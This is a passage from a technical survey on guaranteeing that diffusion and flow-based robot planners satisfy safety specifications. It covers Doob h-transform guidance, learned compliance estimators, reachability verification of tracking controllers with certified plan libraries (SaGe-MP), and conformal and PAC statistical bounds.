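The exact h-transform escapes in continuous time because its correction is unbounded. Projection and rejection sampling escape because they are not added drifts.

Another approach is to choose the correction after seeing the noise. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) do this in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*. A sampler simulates its own noise, so a controller can read each draw before it acts. As in SafeDiffuser's time-varying variant, the rule starts loose enough for the initial noise to satisfy and tightens until it equals the real rule at the end. At every step the correction must meet a discrete-time barrier condition like the one in D-SafeMPC, so the margin never becomes negative, whatever the noise. Because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, the correction can be too. SafeDiffuser also corrects a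 step that already includes its noise.

Gadginmath and colleagues observed no violations on simulated physics, images or robot actions. However, their theorem covers the exact condition, while their algorithm solves a linear approximation of it. They also say that controllers that use only the state cannot in general give an exact guarantee. This is true for finite steps with normally distributed noise, but in continuous time the exact h-transform is a counterexample.

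The proof of their bound on how far guidance changes the distribution has a gap. It treats a guided step as a normal distribution with a shifted mean, but a correction that depends on the noise moves all the violating draws onto a flat surface. A normal distribution gives that surface probability zero, so the divergence between whole runs is infinite, while the proof requires it to be finite.

Deterministic samplers such as DDIM and flow matching add no noise after the initial sample, so Girsanov's theorem does not apply to them. Gadginmath and colleagues note that the guided and unguided output distributions can then be mutually singular, meaning each gives probability one to a set that the other gives probability zero. This makes a guarantee possible but does not provide one. For example, a continuous planner with routes on both sides of an obstacle still produces some paths that collide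 with it.

For a deterministic sampler, $h$ is 1 if the starting noise leads to a compliant plan and 0 otherwise. The gradient of $h$ is zero wherever it exists, so the conditioning happens entirely in the choice of starting noise, as in rejection sampling and certified guidance.

One can still steer a flow by using a correction from a noisy process. *h-Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for image editing. It constructs a noisy process that has the same distribution as the flow at every time, and adds half of that process's h-transform correction to the flow's velocity. The noise fades to zero at the clean end, so a bounded push divided by the noise strength can grow without limit, and Girsanov's theorem may not apply.

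However, a guarantee requires more than fading noise. In the Brownian example, a push of at most $M$ raises the endpoint by at most $MT$, and the accumulated noise can outweigh this even if the noise fades.

### Learning h from the sampler's own runs

For a real planner nobody has a formula for $h$. Guo, Tang and Xu estimate it by running the pretrained sampler many times, checking each output, and training a network $\ell$ to predict the verdict from the intermediate states:

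$$\min_\ell \; \mathbb E\int_0^T \big(\ell(t,Y_t) - \mathbf 1\{Y_T\in C\}\big)^2 dt .$$

The conditional mean, which is $h$, minimizes the expected squared error. This loss is called the martingale loss because $h(t,Y_t)$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value.

A good estimate of $h$ can have a poor gradient. Adding $0.01\sin(100y)$ to $h$ changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1, and dividing by a small $h$ magnifies the error. Guo, Tang and Xu therefore train a second network on the slope itself. Over a short time $\delta$, the changes in $h$ and in $Y$ satisfy, on average,

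$$\frac{\big(h(t+\delta,Y_{t+\delta})-h(t,Y_t)\big)\,(Y_{t+\delta}-Y_t)}{g(t)^2\,\delta} \approx \nabla h(t,Y_t).$$

The covariation loss fits the second network to the left-hand side, which is computed with the learned $h$. The sampler then uses the ratio of the two networks as its correction.

Both losses use only runs of the unguided sampler, which avoids the instability of training on a sampler that keeps changing. But if one run in a million satisfies the rule, collecting a thousand positive examples takes about a billion runs. The method moves the computation of rejection sampling into training, where it has to be done only once for each rule.

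#### What the error bound implies

Guo, Tang and Xu measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let the rule have probability at least $\rho$ under the data, and let the learned correction be within $\eta$ of $\nabla\log h$ everywhere. Their two lemmas together give

$$d_{TV}(\text{target},\,\text{output}) \;\le\; \frac{3}{2\rho}\,d_{TV}(\text{data},\,\text{pretrained model}) + \frac{\eta\, g_{\max}\sqrt T}{2}.$$

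The first term is the pretrained model's error, which grows when the condition is rare. With $\rho = 0.01$, a model error of 0.001 becomes 0.15. This term affects how well the output matches real data but not whether it follows the rule. The second term bounds the violation rate, since the exact sampler never violates the rule. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_{\max} = T = 1$, the rate is at most 5%. The proof leaves out the difference in starting distributions, which can affect the match to the target but not the violation bound.

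A bounded network typically cannot satisfy the uniform error assumption, because the exact correction grows without bound near the end, as in the Brownian example. If the assumption did hold, it would imply a stronger guarantee than the bound. Girsanov's theorem would apply to the bounded difference between the learned and exact corrections, so the two samplers would agree on which events have probability zero, and the learned sampler would comply with probability one in continuous time.

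A more realistic assumption is that the mean-square error is small along compliant runs, which Guo, Tang and Xu say is what their proof technically needs. A bounded network can satisfy this assumption because compliant runs rarely visit states where the correction is enormous. The bound then still limits the violation rate but no longer implies that it is zero.

They also prove a bound in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. This bound has no factor of $1/\rho$, but it requires the data distribution to have a single peak, so it does not apply to a planner with good routes on both sides of an obstacle.

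#### Experiments

The second network helped in both synthetic tests. In the first, a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 4 was conditioned to exceed 3. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the output and the target was 0.069 with the martingale loss alone and 0.044 with both losses. In the second test, a two-dimensional version, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.35 to 0.08.

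A test on share prices was less encouraging. Guo, Tang and Xu conditioned on Tesla's ten-day log return falling below −5%, then measured the return of an equally weighted portfolio of four shares over five of those days. Samples from the pretrained model that met the condition had an average return of −2.2%. At the theoretically correct guidance strength of 1, the guided samples averaged −0.01% with one network and −0.36% with two. Raising the strength to 5 and 2 respectively brought the averages to −1.3% and −1.1%, but guidance with a strength above 1 no longer targets the conditional law, even if the networks are perfect.

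Guo, Tang and Xu tested guidance on exponential data with mean 1, requiring samples to exceed 1. About 9% of the guided samples fell below 1, compared with 63% of the unconditioned distribution. They regard occasional violations as realistic for stress-testing a hospital queue, but a collision-avoidance rule would need a further check.

### Learning h from yes/no labels

Jaiswal and Farooque get their training examples without running the sampler. They label clean examples from the data by whether each passes the check, add a known amount of noise, and train a network to predict the label from the noisy version. The check can be any program, since the method never differentiates it. This would suit temporal logic, because training requires only whether a finished trajectory satisfies the formula, not a smoothed robustness value.

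The main results are for molecules and images. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the rule limited molecular weight and the number of sites that can form hydrogen bonds. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, the rule required a nearly grey image.

| Task | Guidance strength | Samples that comply | Distinct molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0 | 54.3% | 98.0% |
| Molecules | 2 | 88.7% | 92.4% |
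| Molecules | 10 | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| Molecules | 50 | 99.5% | 63.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 0 | 7.2% | – |
| Stable Diffusion | 75 | 60.0% | – |

Even with the strongest guidance, one molecule in 200 still violated the specification, and the molecules became much more repetitive. Jaiswal and Farooque's networks end in a sigmoid, $h = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, for which $\nabla \log h = (1-h)\nabla s$. The learned correction therefore cannot exceed the steepest slope of the score $s$, and the argument about bounded corrections applies. Adding a small constant to $h$ before taking the logarithm reduces the learned correction further where $h$ is close to zero, which is where the exact correction can be largest.

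Rejection sampling competes well when compliance is common. At a compliance rate of 54.3%, it needs an average of 1.84 draws per compliant molecule and does not reduce variety in this way. For the grey pictures, it would need about 14 draws. Guidance needs 1.7 draws, each about 27% slower, so it is between six and seven times faster overall. For an image rule that only 1.7% of samples satisfied, Jaiswal and Farooque measured a saving of 53 to 55 times. A final check on the guided samples would keep this speed and guarantee compliance, but the samples would not follow the exact conditional distribution.

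#### The size of the push

Many guidance methods rescale the gradient to a fixed length, which discards the information in its magnitude. Since $\nabla\log h = \nabla h/h$, the exact push tends to be largest for the samples most likely to fail. In the Brownian example with 0.1 time units left, the push is 17 times stronger at −0.5 than at 0.5.

Jaiswal and Farooque isolated this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept the direction of each push but replaced its size with the average at that noise level. Compliance fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points across two rules and three separately trained classifiers. With one classifier, compliance with a rule about red pixels fell from 99.0% to 80.6%, while image quality barely changed. Weighting the pushes by $1/h$ recovered a third to two-thirds of the loss.

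Equal pushes also reduced compliance in all 26 further configurations, by 1.1 to 22.4 points. Jaiswal and Farooque do not claim the effect for Stable Diffusion, where they did not run the controlled comparison. On that model, a classifier with fixed-length pushes reached 65.1% at its best strength but fell to 24.7% at strength 75.

#### Applying the method to planners

Neither paper tests a robot planner. Labelling the training data would fail on the maze that Giacomarra and colleagues used, because every training route there obeys the rule. Every label would be "yes", the network would learn $h = 1$ everywhere, and the push would be zero. The violations come from the planner's own errors, which the training data do not contain.

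Jaiswal and Farooque show that the data's $h$ and the model's $h$ differ when the model's denoising is inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, cutting the sampler from 1,000 steps to 100 raised the share of unguided samples that met the red-pixel rule from 31.5% to 46.0%. The same cut raised the network's average calibration error on the model's own runs from 0.051 to 0.155, but barely changed its error on noised data. Guidance still worked in that test, but a planner trained only on compliant routes would need labels from its own output, as in the method of Guo, Tang and Xu. Labels from the data could still work for a new obstacle that blocks some of the training routes.

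Combining rules needs similar care. Jaiswal and Farooque add the pushes from separately trained networks, which is exact if the verdicts are independent given the noisy sample. For two molecular rules that were nearly independent, this raised joint compliance from 39.6% to 78.3%. But rules about a route often depend on each other. If a noisy plan is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, "pass left" and "pass right" each have $h = 0.5$. Adding the pushes treats the probability of satisfying both as 0.25, although no route can do both.

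## SaGe-MP: verifying the tracking controller instead of the planner

A robot can violate a specification while following a plan that satisfies it, as happened with many compliant plans in the LTLDoG experiments. SaGe-MP, the method of Nath, Yin and Chou, proves a property of the executed motion. It takes one plan from a generative planner, uses a small neural network controller to follow it, and verifies the controller together with a model of the robot. The planner can be any size because the proof does not involve it.

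Nath and colleagues say that verification tools scale to a few hundred neurons. The 2025 competition results show that the general limit is higher, but a few hundred is more realistic here because the verifier must analyze the robot's motion over 100 time steps, including the network's computation at each one.

Ku and Lyu's PC-Diffuser also tracks waypoints with a controller, because errors can compound when a diffusion model generates actions directly. PC-Diffuser simulates one drive from one starting state, whereas SaGe-MP covers every starting state in a box and every disturbance within set limits.

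### Reachable sets for the closed loop

Let $\tau$ be the chosen plan and $\pi_\theta$ the controller, which reads the robot's state and the plan and outputs a control input. With a model $f$ of the robot and a disturbance $w_k$ at each step, the closed loop is

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\; \pi_\theta(x_k,\tau),\; w_k\big), \qquad x_0 \in \mathcal X_I,\quad w_k \in \mathcal W.$$

The plan is now a list of constants. The reachable set at step $k$ consists of every state the robot can be in at that step, from any starting state in the box $\mathcal X_I$ and under any sequence of disturbances from the box $\mathcal W$. At each step, the verifier computes a larger set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If none of these larger sets touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal region, the robot reaches the goal safely in every case the model covers.

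The bounds are useful only if the verifier takes account of the feedback. Suppose a robot on a line deviates from its plan by $e$, the controller removes half the deviation at each step, and a disturbance adds up to 0.1:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - 0.5\,e_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1.$$

If the deviation starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.2 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that bounds the controller's output separately does not account for the link between the first two terms, as with interval propagation in the earlier denoising example, and its bound after ten steps is 69. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports large errors of this kind when the network and the dynamics are analysed separately.

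Analysing them together leaves a second source of error, the wrapping effect. For example, a system with two state variables might rotate every state by 45 degrees per step. A square of half-width 1 becomes a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has half-width $\sqrt 2$. If the verifier starts the next step from that box, the half-width grows by another factor of $\sqrt 2$. After eight steps every state is back where it began, but the computed box has half-width 16.

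SaGe-MP avoids this by unrolling the loop. It writes all the steps up to time $k$ as one computational graph, with the starting state and the disturbances as inputs and $x_k$ as the output, and bounds the whole graph at once with linear relaxation, using the auto_LiRPA library. The resulting lower and upper bounds have the form

$$A\,x_0 + \sum_{i<k} B_i\,w_i + c .$$

The verifier then finds the extreme values of these expressions over the two boxes. In the rotation example, the eight rotations multiply to the identity, so the bound is exact. In a real loop, relaxing each nonlinear operation still adds some error.

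Unrolling takes a lot of memory and computation, because the graph for the last of 100 steps contains 100 copies of the controller and of the robot model. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, compared methods on a ground robot with a 52-step horizon. Full unrolling ran out of memory on a computer with 32 GB. Step-by-step bounds worked only after they split the starting box into 648 pieces, which took 540 seconds. Their own method took 9 seconds. It computes sets step by step, which is quick, and unrolls part of the loop only where a set violates a constraint.

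The size of the controller matters for the same reason. Nath and colleagues found that larger controllers imitated expert data better and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger because the bounds were looser. They therefore used controllers with two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons each. Over 100 steps, the smaller controller adds 1,600 neurons to the graph. With the larger controller, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons in place of the robot's equations, the graph has 22,400 neurons. They also tried to bound a planner that was a neural ODE with three layers of 256 neurons, which generates a route by solving a differential equation defined by the network. Its simulated trajectories stayed close together, but the computed sets grew without limit.

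The proof establishes a rule of the form "always avoid the obstacles and be in the goal region at the final step". More general temporal rules are harder to check from a sequence of boxes. For example, every trajectory might pass through a charging area, some at step 40 and others at step 60, even though the whole reachable set is never inside it at any single step.

### A library of certified plans

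SaGe-MP stores a library of certified plans, because following only one would be safe but would lose the variety that makes a generative planner worth having. Before deployment, it draws a plan and discards it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal. Otherwise, it computes the reachable sets for tracking the plan and discards the plan if those sets fail the same test. It repeats this until the library holds a chosen number of plans.

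When the robot has to act, the planner generates a new plan. SaGe-MP then finds the stored plan closest to it, measured by the sum of squared distances over all time steps, and the controller follows that stored plan.

This rule preserves the balance between types of route better than certified guidance, where a slightly larger latent box on one side of an obstacle could send 93% of routes that way. The robot follows each stored plan with the probability that a new plan lies closer to it than to any other stored plan. If the planner goes left half the time and the library has a good plan on each side, the robot also goes left about half the time, regardless of how easy either plan was to certify.

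The resulting distribution of plans still differs from the conditional law. Suppose half of the planner's plans go left and half go right, and that half of the left-hand plans are unsafe while all the right-hand ones are safe. Under the conditional law, one plan in three goes left. SaGe-MP replaces each unsafe left-hand plan with the nearest stored plan, which is probably also on the left, so about half of the plans still go left. In this respect, SaGe-MP resembles projection onto a small finite set.

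The nearest plan can also pass an obstacle on the wrong side. Suppose a library contains one plan that passes 1 m to the left of a post and another that passes 0.3 m to the right. A new plan that passes 0.3 m to the left is 0.7 m from the first and 0.6 m from the second, so the robot follows the second and goes right.

Libraries of certified motions are older than generative planners. Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, computed "funnels" for a small aeroplane. A funnel is a region around a manoeuvre that the plane stays inside despite bounded disturbances. During flight, the planning algorithm shifted funnels to the plane's current position and selected one that missed every obstacle the sensors detected. SaGe-MP instead stores plans from a generative model and selects among them by their similarity to a new sample.

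#### How large the library must be

Nath and colleagues prove a bound on the number of plans needed to imitate the planner closely. Let $L$ limit how strongly the executed trajectory depends on the plan, so that moving the plan by a distance $\delta$ moves the trajectory by at most $L\delta$. Take a new plan, and let $p$ be the probability that an independent draw from the planner lands within $\epsilon/L$ of it. Assume that the new plan and all plans that close to it can be certified. The probability that $C$ draws all miss this neighbourhood is

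$$(1-p)^C \le e^{-pC}.$$

If $C \ge \log(1/\alpha)/p$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the library contains a plan whose execution stays within $\epsilon$ of what the robot would have done with the new plan.

For example, if $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound requires $\log(20)/0.05 \approx 60$ draws. For the planar quadcopter described below, one certificate takes about two minutes, so certifying 60 plans one after another would take two hours. Lowering $p$ to 0.001 raises the requirement to 2,996 draws, which would take more than four days. Computing certificates for different plans in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

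The probability $p$ can fall quickly as the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the planner's routes vary smoothly in $d$ independent ways, halving $\epsilon$ divides $p$ by about $2^d$ and multiplies the required number of draws by the same factor. This factor is about 4 for $d = 2$ and about 1,000 for $d = 10$.

The theorem concerns imitation, and safety doesn't depend on it. It applies to one new plan at a time, so a library that is large enough for common plans can be far too small for rare ones. It also assumes that the robot faces no disturbances, and it gives no bound for a new plan that can't be certified, which is when a replacement is most needed.

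In a test on the planar quadcopter, the diffusion planner produced routes above and below an obstacle. Nath and colleagues report that two stored plans were enough to imitate the planner well, and that the error fell further as they increased the number of plans to five.

### Results

The planar quadcopter has six state variables and flies for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds each. The wheeled robot in the table follows simulated unicycle dynamics. "Executed directly" means the robot applied the plan without feedback, and "tracked" means it used the small controller.

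| Planner and robot | Trials | Safe, executed directly | Safe, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, planar quadcopter | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching, planar quadcopter | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | 50 | – | 16% |

For each planner, Nath and colleagues certified plans that were safe from every state in the starting box, which they report as 100% safety. They compare these plans with unscreened ones. Tracking alone removed about three-quarters of the diffusion planner's failures, and selecting certified plans removed the rest.

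The share of plans that were safe when tracked is also an upper limit on the share that can be certified, because a certified plan is safe from every starting state and would have counted as safe in these trials. With the vision-language model, building a library therefore takes at least about six samples per stored plan on average, and more if the verifier's loose bounds reject some safe plans.

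The vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced waypoints from a picture of the scene and a written instruction. Nath and colleagues also used it with a real wheeled robot. In one task the robot had to avoid all the food and drink items on its way to the goal, and in another it had to drive over a burger and avoid the other items. The controller had trained only on routes from a neural ODE planner, but it still followed the new plans, and the robot stayed inside the computed sets. Because the verifier analyses each plan separately, its proof doesn't require the plan to resemble the controller's training data.

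The next table shows how long one certificate took. The starting box limits the position in each direction.

| Robot and model | Half-width of starting box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, known equations | 1.5 | 101 s |
| Unicycle, learned model | 1.5 | 52 s |
| Planar quadcopter, known equations | 0.15 | 123 s |
| Planar quadcopter, learned model | 0.05 | 60 s |
| 12-state quadcopter, known equations | 0.1 | 2,153 s |

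The learned quadcopter model took less time, but its starting box was a third as wide and its disturbance limits were 25 times smaller, so the shorter time doesn't mean that it was easier to verify. For the 12-state quadcopter, 36 minutes of computation covered five seconds of flight.

In all five cases, the starting box has width only in the position coordinates. The proof for the 12-state quadcopter assumes that its initial velocity, tilt and rotation rates are known exactly. A quadcopter that starts with a slight tilt is outside the certified set, even if its position is within the box.

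A learned barrier function did much worse as a safety filter. On the unicycle, only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe, even though the filter overrode the controller whenever an input looked unsafe. Nath and colleagues explain that training usually enforces the barrier inequality only at sampled states, so the inequality can fail at other states. A barrier function verified at every state would not have this weakness.

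### Seven collisions in a million simulations

To show what sampling can miss, Nath and colleagues simulated a planar quadcopter following one plan past an obstacle a million times, and it collided in seven of the runs. At that rate, a tester who ran 100,000 simulations would see no collisions about half the time, and would need around 430,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The computed reachable set touched the obstacle, so SaGe-MP would have rejected the plan without any simulations. Nath and colleagues describe this as certifying that a collision is possible, which is too strong because, as Rober and How point out, a loose set may indicate a violation even when the system is safe. In this example, the seven collisions in simulation prove that a collision is possible.

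The failure rate also depends on how the tester draws the disturbances. Suppose they are independent and uniform between $-w$ and $w$, and their effects add up. After 100 steps the total has a standard deviation of about $5.8w$, but a steady wind of strength $w$ produces a total of $100w$. Random simulations almost never come close to that total, while the reachable set has to cover it. A system with a collision rate of seven in a million under random disturbances could therefore collide much more often in a steady wind.

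### What the certificate assumes

The guarantee is deterministic and holds for every starting state and disturbance in the chosen boxes. It applies only if the real starting states and disturbances stay inside those boxes. If the real disturbances are normally distributed and the limit is three standard deviations, each component exceeds its limit at least once in about 24% of runs with 100 disturbances. The proof doesn't cover those runs, though the robot will not necessarily crash in them.

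Majumdar and Tedrake handle this problem by having their aeroplane constantly check whether it is still inside its funnel and choose another if an unexpectedly strong disturbance has pushed it out. If no funnel is free of obstacles, the aeroplane switches to a failsafe manoeuvre such as hovering. A robot using SaGe-MP would need similar checks, because the rule for choosing the nearest plan includes no failsafe.

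The certificate also holds only for the model $f$, which never matches a real robot exactly. If the model is learned, the proof is about the network that predicts the robot's motion. A large enough disturbance box can cover the difference between model and robot, but someone has to show that the box is large enough, and a larger box makes the reachable sets wider.

The model describes the robot only at discrete time steps. Nath and colleagues used Euler steps of 0.1 seconds for the unicycle. The quadcopter models use steps of 0.05 seconds, during which a drone flying at 2 m/s covers 10 cm. Reachable sets at these steps don't rule out a collision between steps unless the obstacles include a sufficient margin.

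The reachable sets depend only on the plan, the controller and the robot, so they remain valid when obstacles change. To handle a large starting region, Nath and colleagues divided it into a grid, certified a separate plan for each cell, and later checked all the stored sets against new obstacles in 0.12 seconds. However, if a new obstacle blocks every stored plan for a cell, the robot has no certified way to move from there.

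### What is lost when a stored plan replaces a new one

A stored plan may be a poor substitute even when it is safe. A planner that responds to a camera image or an instruction may have changed the route for a reason, such as to wait for someone to pass or to approach an object from a particular side. The selection rule compares only positions, so it does not account for that reason, and the robot loses the behavior if no stored plan includes it.

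*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) keeps the new plan and changes only its speed. The method converts the planner's actions into a trajectory. Before each short movement, it computes where the robot and nearby people or objects could be, and verifies that the robot could still brake safely along the same path. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The check runs 1,000 times a second.

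The experiments compared path-consistent braking with a barrier function that pushes the robot off its path, using three simulated tasks for a robot arm with a moving object nearby. With path-consistent braking, the arm completed an average of 69% or 72% of tasks, depending on whether the rule allowed gentle contact. It averaged 4% with the barrier function and 70% with the safety filter switched off. The barrier function probably did worse because pushing the arm off its path leads it into situations absent from the training data, where the planner's next actions are unreliable.

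SaGe-MP avoids that problem because the controller follows the stored plan to the end without querying the planner again, but this also means the robot cannot adapt along the way. Braking works only if the robot is safe where it stops, and it can't make a route through a wall usable.

Replacement would be unnecessary if a robot could certify each new plan as it arrived. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) brings this closer. Its method describes each reachable set as a linear function of the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error, and passes that description from step to step. In the rotation example, this would preserve the rotation without unrolling the loop. The tool computed reachable sets over 100 steps in 0.14 seconds for a 12-state quadcopter and in 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadcopters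 with 72 state variables. For the six quadcopters, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 simulations.

These times aren't directly comparable with SaGe-MP's 2,153 seconds, because the problems differ. Shen and Chou's sets cover uncertainty in the starting state, while SaGe-MP also allows a new disturbance at every step. Their tool can cover the motion between control updates, which SaGe-MP leaves out, but those bounds get worse over long periods. At five times the usual horizon, 42% of the computed quadcopter trajectories had sets of infinite size, and splitting the starting box reduced this to 24%.

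Shen and Chou used the tool inside a planner that samples many action sequences and computes reachable sets for each. The planner ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block. It weighs a penalty for violations against progress on the task, so it can still choose a sequence whose reachable sets break the rule. A generative planner could use the same computation as a strict test. It would draw several plans, execute only one that passes, and use a safe fallback if none does.

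## Statistical guarantees from samples

Worst-case reachable sets require a model of the robot, and layer-by-layer bounds require the network's weights. A tester who has neither can still run the system many times and bound how often it violates the specification. The bound is always above zero, and it applies only to the conditions of the test.

### The zero-failure bound

The earlier calculation for 200 compliant samples extends to any number $n$ that the tester fixes in advance. If the violation probability is $q$, the chance that all $n$ samples comply is $(1-q)^n$, which is at most $e^{-qn}$. This falls below 5% once $qn$ exceeds $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so after $n$ samples without a violation,

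$$q \le \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{with 95\% confidence.}$$

A bound of one in a million requires three million clean samples. Generating them takes about two hours at the roughly 2.5 milliseconds per trajectory that Giacomarra and colleagues report for a certified GAN planner, but nearly six years if each sample is a one-minute run on a real robot.

One failure raises the bound from $3.0/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If the tester repairs the planner after a failure, the new version needs new samples, and repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If 20 versions all have a violation rate of $3/n$, each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

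### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses samples to compute a margin instead of a failure rate. For example, an engineer may want to know how far a robot strays from its plans, so they can keep the plans that far from obstacles.

The engineer first chooses a score for each run, here the greatest distance between the planned and the driven path. The robot then makes 19 calibration runs that played no part in training. Suppose the three largest scores are 9, 11 and 14 cm. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$ from $n$ runs, the method takes the $k$-th smallest score, where

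$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

For 90% coverage, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the margin is 11 cm.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. A new run brings the number of scores to 20, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is at most 11 cm. The guarantee holds for any planner and any distribution of errors, but the margin is wide if the planner is poor. Since $k$ cannot exceed $n$, 99% coverage needs at least 99 calibration runs.

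The argument assumes exchangeability, which *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the data are reordered. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but doing nineteen runs on a dry floor and one on a wet floor would violate the assumption.

The 90% coverage is an average over situations. Suppose nine runs in ten cross an open floor and one goes through a narrow doorway. A margin that holds on every open floor and fails at every doorway still has 90% coverage. Calibrating separately on doorway runs would fix this case, but nobody can do so for every situation. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) leaves to future work the question of which assumptions would give strong per-situation coverage.

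The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. With 19 runs, about one set in 12 produces a margin whose true coverage is below 80%. Larger sets reduce this variation. If the engineer uses the largest of $n$ scores as the margin, new runs exceed it with an average probability of $1/(n+1)$. For a single calibration set, the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is again about $3/n$.

### Reward intervals for a diffusion planner

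*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper combining conformal prediction with a diffusion planner. Its method, PlanCP, trains Diffuser with an added penalty on a high quantile of the errors between generated and expert trajectories. After training, it runs the planner and computes a conformal interval for the reward.

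Only the second step can give a guarantee for new runs. The model has already fitted the training trajectories, so its errors on them are not exchangeable with its errors on new ones.

PlanCP narrowed the reward interval from 25.4 to 21.7 in a small maze and from 71.1 to 70.7 in a large one, but widened it from 9.1 to 10.2 in a medium one. The average reward across the three mazes rose from 119.5 to 125.3. The interval narrowed on four of six locomotion benchmarks and widened on the other two.

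The target coverage was 90%, but the published formula cuts 10% from each end of the distribution, so the interval contains only about 80% of rewards. Cutting 5% from each end would correct this. The main text reports the widths of the intervals but not the share of test rewards that fell inside them.

A reward interval is also a poor measure of safety. In the small maze, PlanCP's average reward was 116.4, below its interval of 121.1 to 142.9. A few very bad runs may have fallen outside the interval and pulled the average down.

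### Reachable sets learned with a diffusion model

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to recognise reachable states rather than to generate plans. They run a system from random starting states with random inputs and train a DDPM on the states it visits at each time step. To test a state, they add a small amount of known noise and measure how accurately the network estimates that noise. The error tends to be small for states that resemble the training data, so the predicted reachable set at step $k$ contains every state whose error is at most a threshold $q_k$.

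They choose the thresholds on separate calibration data with a procedure called Learn Then Test. For each candidate threshold, it calculates how surprising the observed number of misses would be if the true miss rate exceeded $\alpha$. It then selects the smallest threshold for which this probability is at most $\delta/K$, where $K$ is the number of time steps. The theorem states that

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\Big[\text{for every } k:\; \Pr\big(x_k \notin \hat{R}_k\big) \le \alpha\Big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

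where $x_k$ is the state of a new run and $\hat R_k$ is the predicted set. Such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): the sets are probably valid, and valid sets still miss a small share of states. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 0.2$, which allows a one-in-five chance that calibration produces a set with too high a miss rate.

The table gives the observed miss rates and the overlap with a reference set built from test runs. The overlap is the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together.

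| System | Numbers in the state | Miss rate | Overlap, diffusion | Overlap, polynomial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced oscillator | 2 | 0.08% | 0.887 | 0.381 |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 (2 analysed) | 0.091% | 0.827 | 0.583 |
| Chemical reaction on a grid | 8,192 | 0.008% | – | – |

On the oscillator, a normalizing flow reached an overlap of 0.689. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a continuous one-to-one map cannot represent disconnected regions, the same limitation that makes continuous planners collide with obstacles. With only ten training trajectories, the miss rate on the oscillator was still 0.08% but the overlap fell to 0.07, so validity comes from calibration and not from the quality of the model.

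The guarantee limits the miss rate at each time step, not over a whole run. Each oscillator run has 300 steps, so a miss rate of 0.1% at each step would allow up to 30% of runs to leave the predicted sets at some point. Calibrating one score per run, such as the largest error at any step, would extend the guarantee to the whole run.

The chemical system has too few calibration samples for the theorem to apply. Even with no misses, each step needs about $\log(K/\delta)/\alpha$ samples, by the same calculation as the zero-failure bound. With $K=50$ that is about 5,500, but calibration uses a fifth of the 10,000 simulated runs, which gives only 2,000. With 2,000 samples, the smallest probability the test could return is $0.999^{2000}$, or 13.5%, and it has to be at most 0.4%. Pooling all 50 steps would give 100,000 states, but states from the same run are not independent. The miss rate of 0.008%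 is therefore good test evidence, but it does not come with the PAC guarantee. The oscillator needs about 7,300 samples per step, and the team had 200,000.

The method can quickly test whether a given state belongs to the set, but a planner would have to test every point of an obstacle to show that the set avoids it. A fine grid can approximate this in two dimensions but not in thousands.

### Training a flow policy for tight bounds

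Statistics can also cover the part of a system that is too large to verify. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a robot arm that chooses its actions from camera images, and how much its commands can change if a camera shifts by up to 1 mm along each axis and rotates by up to 1 degree around it.

A large, fixed image network compresses the camera views into 32 numbers. A small flow-matching network converts these numbers, the robot's state, and the task into ten successive actions. Huang and colleagues propagate a box of possible values for the 32 numbers through the small network as a zonotope, a set whose coordinates share coefficients. The current point and its velocity keep the same coefficients, so the bound avoids the looseness that interval propagation introduces when a step adds two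 related quantities.

To make propagation easier, the team replaced smooth activation functions with ReLUs and used a single Euler step. They also used set-based training, which adds the width of the resulting action set to the training loss. This follows the same principle as Gowal and colleagues' finding that interval bounds become tight when training includes them.

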